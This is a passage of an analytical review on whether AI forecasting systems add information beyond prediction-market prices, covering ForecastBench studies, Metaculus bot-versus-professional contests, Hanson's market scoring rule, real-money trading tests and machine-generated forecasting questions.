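The institute planned to replace the two-year-old superforecaster forecasts with a new round in autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results yet. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement for the claim that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ForecastBench.

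## How much resolved forecasts add to the market price

Hardly any entry on ForecastBench has beaten the market price, but a forecaster that is less accurate than the price can still improve predictions when combined with it, as the two-signal example showed. Researchers test whether real forecasters do this by checking, on resolved questions, whether the price and the forecast together predict outcomes better than the price alone.

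The two largest studies of this kind seem to disagree. In June 2026, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reported that language models contributed close to nothing. Seven months earlier, Alur and colleagues found that Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster should get about a third of the weight when combined with prices from liquid markets.

### Standard model runs over 25 rounds

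Vaticinus used the model runs that ForecastBench makes in every round, which range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations. The average incremental log-likelihood across the 370,972 forecasts was 0.0046 nats, or 0.0012 nats after correction for small-sample bias. With that much information, a bettor trading without fees would grow their wealth by about 0.12% per question, compared with 5.5% in the two-signal example. As a check, Vaticinus fitted the regressions on half of the July 2024 questions and scored them on the other half, which gave −0.001 nats.

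The contribution did not grow as the models improved.

| Method | Change per year (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 rounds | −0.0040 | −0.0078 to −0.0017 |
| Rounds weighted by number of questions | −0.0020 | −0.0078 to +0.0002 |
| Without the five smallest rounds | −0.0035 | −0.0079 to −0.0008 |
| By the models' release dates | −0.0012 | −0.0020 to −0.0006 |

The corrected average for models released in 2026 is −0.0024 nats, but this does not show that newer models know less. The true contribution cannot be negative, because a regression can always give a useless forecast zero weight, so noise or too large a correction must have lowered the average by at least 0.0024 nats. The newest models also appear in the smallest rounds. With 50 questions, the incremental log-likelihood of a worthless forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.014 nats, and averaging over many models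 only partly reduces this noise because they all answer the same questions. A contribution of 0.01 nats could therefore go undetected in the 2026 rounds.

Vaticinus calculates that even on the most favourable estimate of the trend, models would need more than a century to match the superforecasters. This calculation extrapolates from two years of noisy estimates and covers only ForecastBench's own runs, in which models had at most a set of news summaries to read.

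The most informative single model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 0.013 nats. The two models with the best Brier scores, Grok-beta and o3, contributed 0.004 and −0.001 nats. This measure is too noisy to rank individual models, so Llama's lead may be due to chance.

Systems from outside teams, many with search and other tools, did somewhat better. They averaged 0.0040 nats over 13 rounds, and the difference from the standard runs was barely significant (p = 0.04). But the average falls to about zero without the best round. Vaticinus therefore presents it only as a hypothesis that research adds information and model size does not.

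### The superforecasters in July 2024

A result near zero would mean little if nobody could score higher on these questions, so Vaticinus applied the same measure to the 23 superforecasters from the July 2024 round, who had each answered 20 to 56 market questions. Their average contribution was 0.109 nats before the bias correction and 0.091 after it, with an interval of 0.060 to 0.124. The median of their forecasts contributed 0.117.

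Vaticinus puts the ratio between the human and model contributions at about 75 to 1. This ratio is not very informative because its denominator, 0.0012, is so close to zero that a small change in it would double or halve the ratio. The difference is more useful. On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters contributed 0.084 nats and the 130 model configurations −0.003, a gap of 0.087. Vaticinus resampled the questions to calculate an interval for this gap of 0.004 to 0.177. It is much wider than the interval for the superforecasters' average because a few surprising outcomes can help or hurt all of them at once.

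The superforecasters' result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the questions were independent, a forecast that added nothing to the price would show a gain at least as large as the median's uncorrected 0.126 nats less than once in 5,000 tries, although this calculation relies on large-sample theory and there were only 56 questions. In the encompassing regression, the coefficient on the superforecasters' forecasts was 0.62 (interval 0.29 to 1.41), and the coefficient on the price was not distinguishable from zero. One would expect this from forecasters who had seen the price and used it well.

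### The age of the price

The size of the superforecasters' advantage depends heavily on which day's price they are compared with. Three studies have measured it on the July 2024 round.

| Study | Questions | Price | Superforecasters' Brier score | Price's Brier score | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaticinus | 56 | Probably the freeze value | 0.087 | 0.131 | 0.044 |
| Alur and colleagues | 76 | Freeze value | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.022 |
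| Dominus | 57 | Due-date price | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.017 |

Vaticinus does not state which day's price it used. For dataset questions, however, it describes its reference as the raw level of the series, which ForecastBench records as the freeze value. Alur and colleagues say they used the price in the forecasters' prompts, which is also the freeze value.

The superforecasters' edge is about 60% smaller in Dominus's comparison than in Vaticinus's, almost entirely because the newer price was more accurate. Their score is nearly the same in both. Summed over all the questions, the squared errors are about 7.3 for the older price and 5.7 for the newer one. Two questions on which the price rose from 10% to 90% before the event happened would account for the whole difference.

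The low score for the price in the middle row probably has another cause. The price's total error on the 76 questions is 76 × 0.096, which is also about 7.3, so the 20 extra questions seem to have added almost no error. That would happen if those questions had not yet resolved and Alur and colleagues scored them against a later crowd forecast, as ForecastBench originally did. Some of the 76 questions had resolution dates as late as 2050.

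Ten days usually make less difference than this. In Dominus's comparison across many rounds, the newer price was better by only 0.0076, about a quarter of the difference in July 2024. Those ten days were unusually eventful in American politics. Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt on 13 July, and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July. The older prices would have been badly outdated on any question that depended on these events.

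Vaticinus checked whether the superforecasters had simply answered questions on which the price was easy to beat. Prices on their 56 questions were slightly closer to 50% than on the full set, an average of 36 points away, compared with 39. That distance measures the market's uncertainty, not its error. If the prices were calibrated, their expected Brier score would be at most 0.123 on the superforecasters' questions and 0.096 on the full set. The old price actually scored 0.131 and 0.069, so it did worse than its own odds implied on the superforecasters' questions and better than the limit on the full set.

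The superforecasters could read the news and look up the current price up to the day they answered. Copying the due-date price would have given an edge of about 0.03 over the freeze value in this round, so newer information could explain well over half of the 0.044 edge. Some of the standard runs gave the models news summaries, but others gave them no news, so the comparison between 0.091 and 0.0012 nats is partly between forecasters with different access to recent news.

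An edge of 0.017 remains against the due-date price, and Dominus's interval for it barely excludes zero. Nobody seems to have calculated the incremental log-likelihood against that price. If the incremental log-likelihood shrank in proportion to the edge, the median would add about 0.05 nats rather than 0.117. That would still be far more than the standard model runs added, and about as much as the model in the two-signal example did.

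The outside systems could also look up newer prices, so the same problem affects them. By the same rough proportion, a system that copied the due-date price would appear to add about 0.02 nats beyond the freeze value, five times the outside systems' average of 0.0040 nats. Their average is therefore no evidence that they had found information that the market price did not already reflect by the due date.

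### What search added to the AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues also used questions from the July 2024 round, so they tested their system on much the same ones as the models that added nothing to the market price in Vaticinus's analysis. They ran the system with and without search, and with and without the market price.

| Forecast | Brier score on 76 questions |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
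| Model with price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model did worse than the market price even when shown it, which agrees with Vaticinus. With search, it did better than the price even without seeing it. The two studies therefore disagree mainly because they tested different kinds of forecaster. Vaticinus tested each model configuration separately, whereas the AIA Forecaster averages ten runs, has another model resolve disagreements between them with further searches, and then makes the combined forecast more extreme.

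Alur and colleagues fitted their weighted average of system and price to these questions as well as to their set from liquid markets.

| Questions | System alone | Price alone | Weighted average | Weight on system | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 87% | 42% to 100% |
| 1,610 from liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% | 12% to 47% |

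On the ForecastBench questions, adding the market price to the system's forecasts made them slightly worse. This does not show that the system does not need the market price, because the price was already in its prompt, and adding a price again does not improve a forecast that has already used it properly. Without the price, the system's score was 0.085. The interval for the price's weight is also wide, extending up to 58%.

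The system's searches apparently ran up to 21 July 2024, the day forecasts were due, but the price in its prompt was about ten days older. The system's total squared error over the 76 questions was about 1.6 points lower than that price's. On the questions that Dominus examined, the newer price improved on the older one by about the same amount. The two sets of questions are not identical, but the similarity suggests that copying the current price might have done about as well as the system.

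### Liquid markets and a live test

On the questions from liquid markets, where ForecastBench's ten-day gap does not apply, the system did worse than the price (p = 0.06). The weighted average of the system's forecast and the price still did better than either alone, as would be expected if the system had some information that traders lacked. It improved on the price's Brier score by 0.005, or 0.01 to 0.02 nats by the same rough conversion as before. This is about ten times the contribution of the standard model runs, but well below the superforecasters' figure. A weighted average also tends to understate what a forecast adds, so a more flexible combination might have improved the score further.

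The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, five from each. If the bootstrap that produced the interval treated all 1,610 as independent, the true interval is wider. In the extreme case, where five questions on one market are no more informative than one, it would be about 2.2 times as wide and would include a weight of zero. Alur and colleagues report an interval of 53% to 80% for the weight on the price. One of the published limits is presumably wrong, because the two weights must add up to 100% and the lower limit of 12% for the system's weight implies an upper limit of 88% for the price's.

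Leaked outcomes could also produce an improvement this small. Suppose the system had found the answers to some questions that the market priced at 50% and forecast them with certainty. Giving the system's forecasts a third of the weight would reduce the squared error on each of those questions from 0.25 to 0.11. Leaks on 3% to 4% of the questions would be enough to explain the whole gain. Alur and colleagues found that leaks had little effect on the system's ForecastBench score, but that check did not cover the liquid markets.

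The word "liquid" may also suggest more trading than there was. A market qualified if it had been open for at least a week and at least 5,000 contracts had changed hands. If each contract paid $1, 5,000 contracts would have sold for at most $5,000 in total. Some of the improvement may have come from the smaller markets, where prices are probably less accurate.

Testing on unresolved markets avoids leaked outcomes. Alur and colleagues ran the system every night from 15 to 21 August 2025, without giving it prices and with the main prediction-market sites blocked. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system scored 0.100 on them, slightly better than the market price's 0.111, but confirming a difference that small would take more than a thousand independent questions, so the two are statistically tied. Matching the market without being given its price is still encouraging, and it makes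 it less likely that leaks explain all of the system's performance in the backtests.

Without search, the same system scored 0.361 on those 64 markets, much worse than a constant 50% forecast. Its useful information therefore came from what it read that week. News stories that quoted betting odds could have supplied part of it. Alur and colleagues did not report how the system's forecasts scored when combined with the price on these markets, so the live test cannot confirm the one-third weight.

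### Mixtures that failed on new markets

In a master's thesis at Delft, *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, Halldórsson (2026) found no benefit from combining models' forecasts with Polymarket prices. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Google's Gemma 3, received news summaries and made forecasts at three stages of each market's life. None was more accurate than the price. The gap in accuracy was smallest in markets with little trading, as one would expect if their prices contained less information.

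Halldórsson first tried fixed mixtures, such as half the price and half the models' average, and all of them did worse than the price. But the thesis judged them by the median difference in Brier scores, which favours the more extreme forecast. Suppose the price is 90%, the mixture is 80% and the true chance is 80%. The mixture scores worse whenever the event happens, which is four times in five, so the median difference favours the price. The mixture still has the better average score, 0.16 against 0.17, because it does much better when the event does not happen. The thesis therefore does not show that the fixed mixtures added nothing.

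A regression with weights estimated from the data did about as well as the market on that same data. To test it on new data, Halldórsson left out one market at a time, fitted the regression to the rest, and used it to trade in the omitted market, buying one contract at each stage whenever the forecast differed from the price. The average profit per trade fell from 9.8 cents on the original data to 0.7 cents. The models' forecasts were so similar that the coefficients had very large standard errors, so the regression had probably fitted noise in the sample.

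On new markets, a rule that always bet on the market's favourite earned almost four times as much as the regression. But both made only about 160 trades in one-dollar contracts. Luck alone would typically change the total profit from that many trades by around $4, which is more than the roughly $3 gap between the two strategies. The regression's apparent success did not carry over to new markets, but the test is too small to rule out a modest contribution from the models.

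### Comparisons without a combination

Several other studies compare models' forecasts with a price or a simple reference but do not combine the forecasts with it. Prophet Arena comes closest to testing models against the market. GPT-5 only tied with the price there, and it was given the price in its prompt, so it could have tied by following the price with small adjustments that added nothing.

Prophet Arena also gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Vaticinus points out that this weighting does not measure what a forecast adds to the price. A question can separate models well because the weaker ones miss relevant information, even when the price already reflects all of it.

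Douven compared each of the 15 models with Manifold's price at that model's training cutoff, so that the market would not have later information than the model. The models' Brier scores were between 1.6 and 2.6 times the market's, and about twice as high on average. Some questions had no price that early, so Douven used the market's opening probability for them. Leaving those questions out hardly changed the average.

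On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, a simple average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313. A regression trained on older questions scored 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Models with so little information about the outcomes are unlikely to improve a good price by much, but Douven did not test this by fitting a combination of the forecasts and the price.

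A more recent study uses a much weaker reference. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the later questions, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of questions that resolved to yes scored about 0.216. Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

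A skill of 11% to 15% against the base rate shows that the models learned something from the questions. They may simply have learned which kinds of event rarely happen, which traders also know. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so their results cannot show how much the models would add to those prices.

Their separation of old and new questions is also flawed. They treated questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as later than the Claude models' training data, but they list a training cutoff of January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. That model could have seen some of the answers, though its score of 0.189 doesn't suggest that it benefited.

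### Accuracy and correlation with the crowd

A more accurate model does not necessarily add more to a crowd forecast. Vaticinus cites a 2026 paper by Jeddi, Segovia-Martín and Servan-Schreiber on the "accuracy–correlation effect", in which language models' forecasts become more correlated with the human consensus as the models become more accurate, and so add less when combined with it. Vaticinus describes its own finding as the same effect measured with prices. The finding is compatible with the effect but is a weak test of it, because the models added close to nothing from the start.

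The two-signal example shows when the effect should appear. In the next table, the model's Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.16 in two ways.

| Model | Brier score | Correlation with price | Added to price (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with its own signal right 70% of the time | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.053 |
| Improves by learning the traders' signal instead | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Improves its own signal to 80% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.126 |

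The correlation with the price rises in both cases, because accurate forecasts of the same events tend to be similar. But the model's contribution disappears in one case and more than doubles in the other. A rising correlation is therefore a warning only if the model is improving by learning what traders already know. That seems the more likely explanation for a system that reads public news, since traders read it too.

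Correlations between different models' errors are also easy to misread. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions, and concluded that the three behave like a single source with some noise. But if error means the outcome minus the forecast, the traders' and model's errors in the original two-signal example have a correlation of 0.73, even though their evidence is entirely separate. Neither is ever certain of the outcome, so both are wrong in the same direction on every question. A correlation of 0.77 could therefore come from models that share little evidence.

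Testing which forecasts improve a combination is more informative. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions from Metaculus' AI benchmark. The best ensembles combined models that were accurate but differed from one another, and xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less correlated with the rest. Douven's regression likewise gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to models with good scores. An evaluator could use the same method with the market price always included in the ensemble, which would favour models whose forecasts contain information that the price lacks.

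## Live contests and questions where copying earns little or nothing

Evaluators use regressions and weighted averages to look for added information after the forecasts are in. An organiser can instead design the contest to remove the reward for copying, by hiding the crowd forecast, crediting only improvements on the current price, or asking questions that have no crowd forecast.

### Peer scores and hidden forecasts

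Metaculus ranks forecasters by how much better they do than one another. Its peer score uses the logarithm of the probability that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better:

Peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − average of ln *p* among the other forecasters)

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the peer scores on any question add up to zero. A forecaster who matches the average of the others therefore scores zero, but one who can see the others' forecasts can easily do better.

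Suppose three people put the chance of a rate cut at 60%, 80% and 95%. A copier averages their forecasts in log odds and submits 82.9%.

| | Others' average log score | Copier's log score | Copier's peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank cuts rates | −0.262 | −0.188 | +7.4 |
| The bank does not cut | −1.841 | −1.766 | +7.4 |

The copier gains 7.4 points whatever the bank does. The same method works whenever the other forecasters disagree, because the log-odds average of their forecasts always gets a better log score than they get on average.

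The community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so copying it does not guarantee a gain on every question, but it scores very well over many questions. *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus' report on its bot contest of early 2026, says that the community prediction has an average peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top ten on the site's global leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. A user who copied it promptly would have been one of the most successful forecasters on the site. Until March 2024, Metaculus scored tournaments against the median of the other forecasts, which would have given such a user a score of about zero.

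Metaculus hides the community prediction for the first part of many tournament questions to prevent copying. A "spot" score counts only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when Metaculus reveals the community prediction. Ordinary scores average over the whole time a question is open, so a forecaster can still gain by copying the community prediction once it is visible.

The contests for bots are stricter. In 2024 Metaculus hid the community prediction for the 24 hours that a question was open, and scored the forecast in place when it closed. By spring 2026 each question was open for only 90 minutes, and bots could not see one another's forecasts.

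### Bots against professional forecasters

In most seasons, Metaculus has also paid a team of professional forecasters to answer some of the bots' questions in a private tournament. It takes the ten bots with the best record on the remaining questions, combines their forecasts into one, and does the same for the professionals. On a yes-or-no question the combined forecast is the median. The head-to-head score is then

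100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

for the outcome that happened. The seasons up to mid-2025 come from *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus' own analyses, and the latest one from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
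| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to +6 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. The improvement is four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two seasons had different questions.

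The bots' score barely changed between spring and summer 2026 (p = 0.784), and neither result differs significantly from zero. This doesn't prove the two sides are equal, because the summer interval in the table is wide enough to include a lead of several points for either side. That interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the gap.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and in summer four did. But the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, whereas each bot worked alone. A professional could therefore adjust a forecast towards those of a small and very good group. Comparing the two teams' combined forecasts removes much of this advantage, which may be why the teams were much closer than the individuals.

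Metaculus designed these contests to compare forecasters, and they are better evidence for that comparison than most. The bots answered before the outcomes occurred, so they could not have found them by searching. Unlike the parity that the Forecasting Research Institute announced on ForecastBench, this near-tie did not depend on comparing forecasts made two years apart.

### What the bots could still see

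Even with the community prediction hidden, bots could look for relevant markets on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, and some did. The spring questions were about petrol prices, Tesla's deliveries and a possible stock-market flotation of OpenAI, which are the sort of events that exchanges also cover. One developer quoted in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* said checking prediction markets was one of the two most useful additions to the bot. Another recommended combining base rates with market prices and community predictions.

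A third developer's bot, by contrast, came 20th in autumn 2025 without using any crowd forecast, then dropped to about 63rd in spring, when it blended in community predictions. But the developer had made several other changes at the same time, including a rule that stopped the bot from forecasting when its research was thin.

*What AI forecasting strategy works best* surveyed bot makers and found that bots that checked similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.34 across 41 bots. The p-value was 0.031, but the result was no longer significant after correction for the 33 features tested. The survey question also combined markets with Metaculus' own older questions, and bots that look up markets may score higher because they do more research of every kind.

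So the results do not show how well the bots would forecast without any crowd. Nothing suggests that the professionals lacked access to the same markets, so the comparison between the teams is fair, but some of both teams' accuracy may come from traders' prices. Metaculus could measure this by entering another bot that submits the outside market's price wherever it finds a matching contract.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the public on about fifty questions. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville regards such standings as closer to exhibition results than to a strict head-to-head test. Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. Scott Alexander noted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that only two of the ten best humans from the spring Cup were in the top ten of the summer Cup at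 that point, and that one of the leading bots had fallen to 40th.

### Paying forecasters to move the price

Under the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, forecasters can see the current price but earn nothing by repeating it. They take turns. Each one sees the latest probability, may replace it with a new one, and later receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. With the log score, the payment is

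ln(new probability of the actual outcome ÷ previous probability of the actual outcome)

Suppose the current forecast is 60% and the true chance is 75%.

| New forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (copier) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.22 | −0.47 | +0.05 |
| 90% | +0.41 | −1.39 | −0.04 |

Moving the forecast from 60% to 75% pays ln(0.75/0.60), or 0.22, if the event happens. Moving it to 90% goes in the right direction but too far, and loses money on average. Like the edge, the payment is strictly proper, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

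The organiser's total payment on a question equals the last forecast's score minus the first one's, because the scores in between cancel out. If the organiser starts at 50%, the total can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however many people take part. *ForesightFlow* (2026) describes this limit on the organiser's loss as one of the rule's main attractions, and *Evidence Markets* (2026) treats the loss as the cost of collecting the information.

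In practice, traders buy and sell shares instead of announcing probabilities. Each share in the right outcome pays $1. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold so far, the total that traders have paid in is set by

*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

and the price of "yes" is e^(*q*₁/*b*) divided by the sum in brackets. The constant *b* determines how many shares it takes to move the price. Taking logarithms of the price gives *b* ln(price) = *q*₁ − *C*. A trader who buys "yes" shares therefore makes a profit, if the event happens, of

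shares bought − cost = *b* × ln(new price ÷ old price)

which is *b* times the payment in the table. With *b* = 100, moving the price from 60% to 75% means buying 69 shares for $47. The trader gains $22 if the event happens and loses the $47 if it does not.

The rule also rewards added information, as measured by the incremental log-likelihood. In the two-signal example, the traders first move the price to 80% or 20%. The model then combines its own signal with that price, and its expected payment is 0.053, the number of nats it adds. If the model had just agreed with the traders, it would have earned nothing, however accurate its forecast.

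A copier can still profit when another market has a newer price than the contest, just as it can show an edge when an evaluator compares it with an outdated price. If the contest's price is 60% and Polymarket has just moved to 75%, a bot that moves the contest to 75% has an expected gain of 0.05, though the organiser at least gets a better price.

Honesty is also the best policy only for a trader who cares solely about the expected payoff from the current round. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which used the rule to study trading among language models, states this condition explicitly. A trader who expects to trade again might move the price the wrong way, let others follow, and profit from correcting it.

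Adding more AI traders may not add much information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran ten agents, mainly based on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, through 50 questions under this rule. All ten were often right together and often wrong together, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Differences in question difficulty would produce some of this agreement, but once one such agent has moved the price, the next nine probably have little to add.

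### Trading for real money

Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers instead of using Hanson's rule, but the incentive is similar. A trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, and one who disagrees has to be right by more than the trading costs to make a profit.

*PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test for AI trading agents, gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate purchase as 7% of the price times one minus the price, with the price in dollars. That is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and 1.12 cents on an 80-cent one. The forecaster who correctly moves from 80% to 82% expects to gain 2 cents per contract, so the fee takes more than half of the gain, and paying one cent above the midpoint between the bid and ask prices would take the rest.

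The fee is a quarter as large for traders who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it. But others are most likely to accept when they know something the trader doesn't, so a trader who waits may lose money even after buying cheaply.

A small edge is also hard to confirm. Suppose an AI system buys 50-cent contracts on events with a true chance of 53%. After the fee, its expected profit is 1.25 cents per contract, but the result of a single contract is typically 50 cents above or below the average. The system would need about 6,400 independent bets for the expected profit to be two standard errors above zero. A month of trading rarely includes that many unrelated events.

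*Prediction Arena* (2026) gave AI models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket between 9 February and 9 March 2026. The models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket. The same models traded on both exchanges over the same period, so their general forecasting ability can't explain the difference. On Polymarket they could choose from every market on the exchange, which may have let them avoid subjects they knew little about or led them to risk less. A copier that agreed with every price would have made no trades and lost nothing, beating the models' average on both exchanges.

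This is the clearest published record, but it covers one month and a handful of models. The models probably bet on many of the same events, so one surprising result could have hurt several of them. A newer group traded simulated money for only three days, which is far too short a time to tell whether they were better.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one founder of a forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but both claims are anecdotes because neither comes with a list of trades, the fees paid or the money added along the way.

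If the first story is accurate, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Fair bets give at most a 1 in *K* chance of multiplying a stake *K* times, and this stake grew about 57,000 times. But a fast program can also profit without forecasting, by buying on one exchange when the price on another has already moved, or by earning the gap between buying and selling prices. The founder also said he could not repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar systems were now competing for the rest. That fits a program that corrected carelessly set prices in small markets at least as well as one that forecast events unusually well.

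More modest claims need more caution, because teams that lose money seldom publish. Suppose 100 teams with no edge each buy 400 contracts at 50 cents. Their profits will have a standard deviation of about 5% of the money staked, and the luckiest team will probably make around 12%, or about 9% after fees of 3.5%. If only that team publishes, readers will see its profit but not the results of the other 99. An investor could guard against this selection by asking for the results of every account a company had opened, or by choosing the system first and following its trades from then on.

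### Questions written by machines

A system can't copy a price for a question that nobody trades. Until recently, organisers who wanted thousands of such questions had to generate them from regular data series, so the questions were repetitive. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models with web access to write more varied ones.

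The questions came from 2,000 news articles and 500 written explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. One model generated up to seven questions from each, another added precise criteria for deciding the answer, and others removed any question that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. This left 1,499 of the 14,073 questions, on topics including court cases, regulation, hurricanes and the Gaza negotiations.

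Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro later searched for the answers, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 broke ties. An expert checked 100 answers by hand and found four errors. The expert also judged that three of the 100 questions should have been annulled, a lower rate than on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

Without a price, the base rate is the natural reference. About 29% of the questions resolved to yes, close to the 30% that is usual on Metaculus. An evaluator could therefore have chosen a constant 30% forecast in advance, which would have scored 0.207.

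| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against a constant 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 30% | 0.207 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 35% |

The stronger models did better, as they should on a useful test. In a separate experiment on some of the questions, splitting each into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, where lower is better.

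Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is less secure than it looks, because Gemini also resolved most of the questions. If it misread a question the same way when forecasting and when resolving it, its wrong forecast would have been scored as correct. Such errors on 2% of questions would be enough to produce the whole lead if Gemini had forecast 90% for the wrong answer each time and GPT-5 had forecast 10%. Using a different company's model to resolve the questions would remove the doubt.

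Crowd forecasts may also have been available for some of the questions. Many questions came from current news, and some concerned elections and the economy, so a search could have turned up betting odds on the same event or a closely related one. An evaluator could search for matching betting contracts when writing the questions and report results that exclude any question with a match.

### "Nothing will change" as the new shortcut

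Most forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and most of the time it doesn't. In Metaculus' spring 2026 contest, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice, and it also gives a forecaster the status quo to copy when there is no market price.

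A constant 30% forecast is too weak a reference for detecting this. Suppose half the questions concern dramatic changes that happen 10% of the time, such as a minister's resignation within a month, and the other half concern events that happen 50% of the time. The overall rate is 30%, and always forecasting 30% gives a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster that reads no news but can tell the two kinds of question apart, and gives 10% or 50% accordingly, scores 0.17, which is a skill score of 19% relative to the constant forecast.

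A stricter reference would be the past rate for the particular kind of event. The bot maker who recommended combining base rates with market prices had built a system that gave each question a historical base rate before the language model saw any news, and limited how far the model could move from it. Such a system may forecast well, but to find out whether the model contributes anything, an evaluator would have to enter the base rates alone as a competing forecaster, or use them instead of the price when calculating the incremental log-likelihood.

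Rewording questions catches only the crudest version of the shortcut. A bot that tends to answer no will give a low probability both to "Will the ceasefire hold until December?" and to "Will the ceasefire collapse before December?" A bot that expects the status quo will give a high probability to the first and a low one to the second, so its answers are consistent and the test misses it. A better test is to ask about many similar cases, such as twenty ceasefires. A forecaster with real information should give higher chances of collapse to the ones that collapse, while one that relies on the status quo will give them all nearly the same number.

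Scoring only the questions where something changed would reward forecasters for predicting change everywhere, because their false alarms would never be scored.

### Private and conditional questions

An organisation can also ask about its own affairs, such as whether a project will finish on time or a new employee will stay for a year. No market covers these questions, and the relevant documents are not on the web. The reference could be a sealed estimate from the manager in charge or the organisation's own record, such as the share of past projects that finished on time. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, which reviewed about 80 outside papers, articles and benchmarks, found no test of AI systems on internal questions with internal documents. It suggests that AI systems could do notably worse on such questions because their training data is mostly public.

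People already commission forecasts on public questions that have no market price. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance after five minutes, at a cost of $8, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

The agreement is reassuring but weak evidence of skill. All three could have started from the assumption that ambitious medical projects rarely succeed on schedule, and a forecaster that gave 7% to every such project would have agreed with them too. The outcome will not be known until 2040. Asking about fifty medical projects with deadlines in the next year would be more informative, because it would show whether the systems can tell likely successes from likely failures.

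Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether unemployment will rise if the central bank cuts rates. These questions often have no market, but a forecaster may be able to work out an answer from the prices in two other markets. If traders put the chance of a cut at 40%, and the chance of both a cut and higher unemployment at 30%, the implied probability is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. An evaluator should use the implied probability as the reference wherever both markets exist.

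Evaluators can only score a conditional question if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 40% chance of coming true, they would need to ask two and a half times as many questions, on average, to get the same number of scores as they would from unconditional questions.

The answer may also not be what the user wanted to know. Central banks tend to cut rates when they expect trouble, so unemployment may well rise after a cut that did nothing to cause it. Alexander argues that conditional markets cannot be worded to avoid this problem, whereas a user can ask an AI for the effect of the cut. But nobody observes what would have happened without the cut, so a good record on ordinary questions is only indirect support for the AI's answer.

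### Checks that need no outcome

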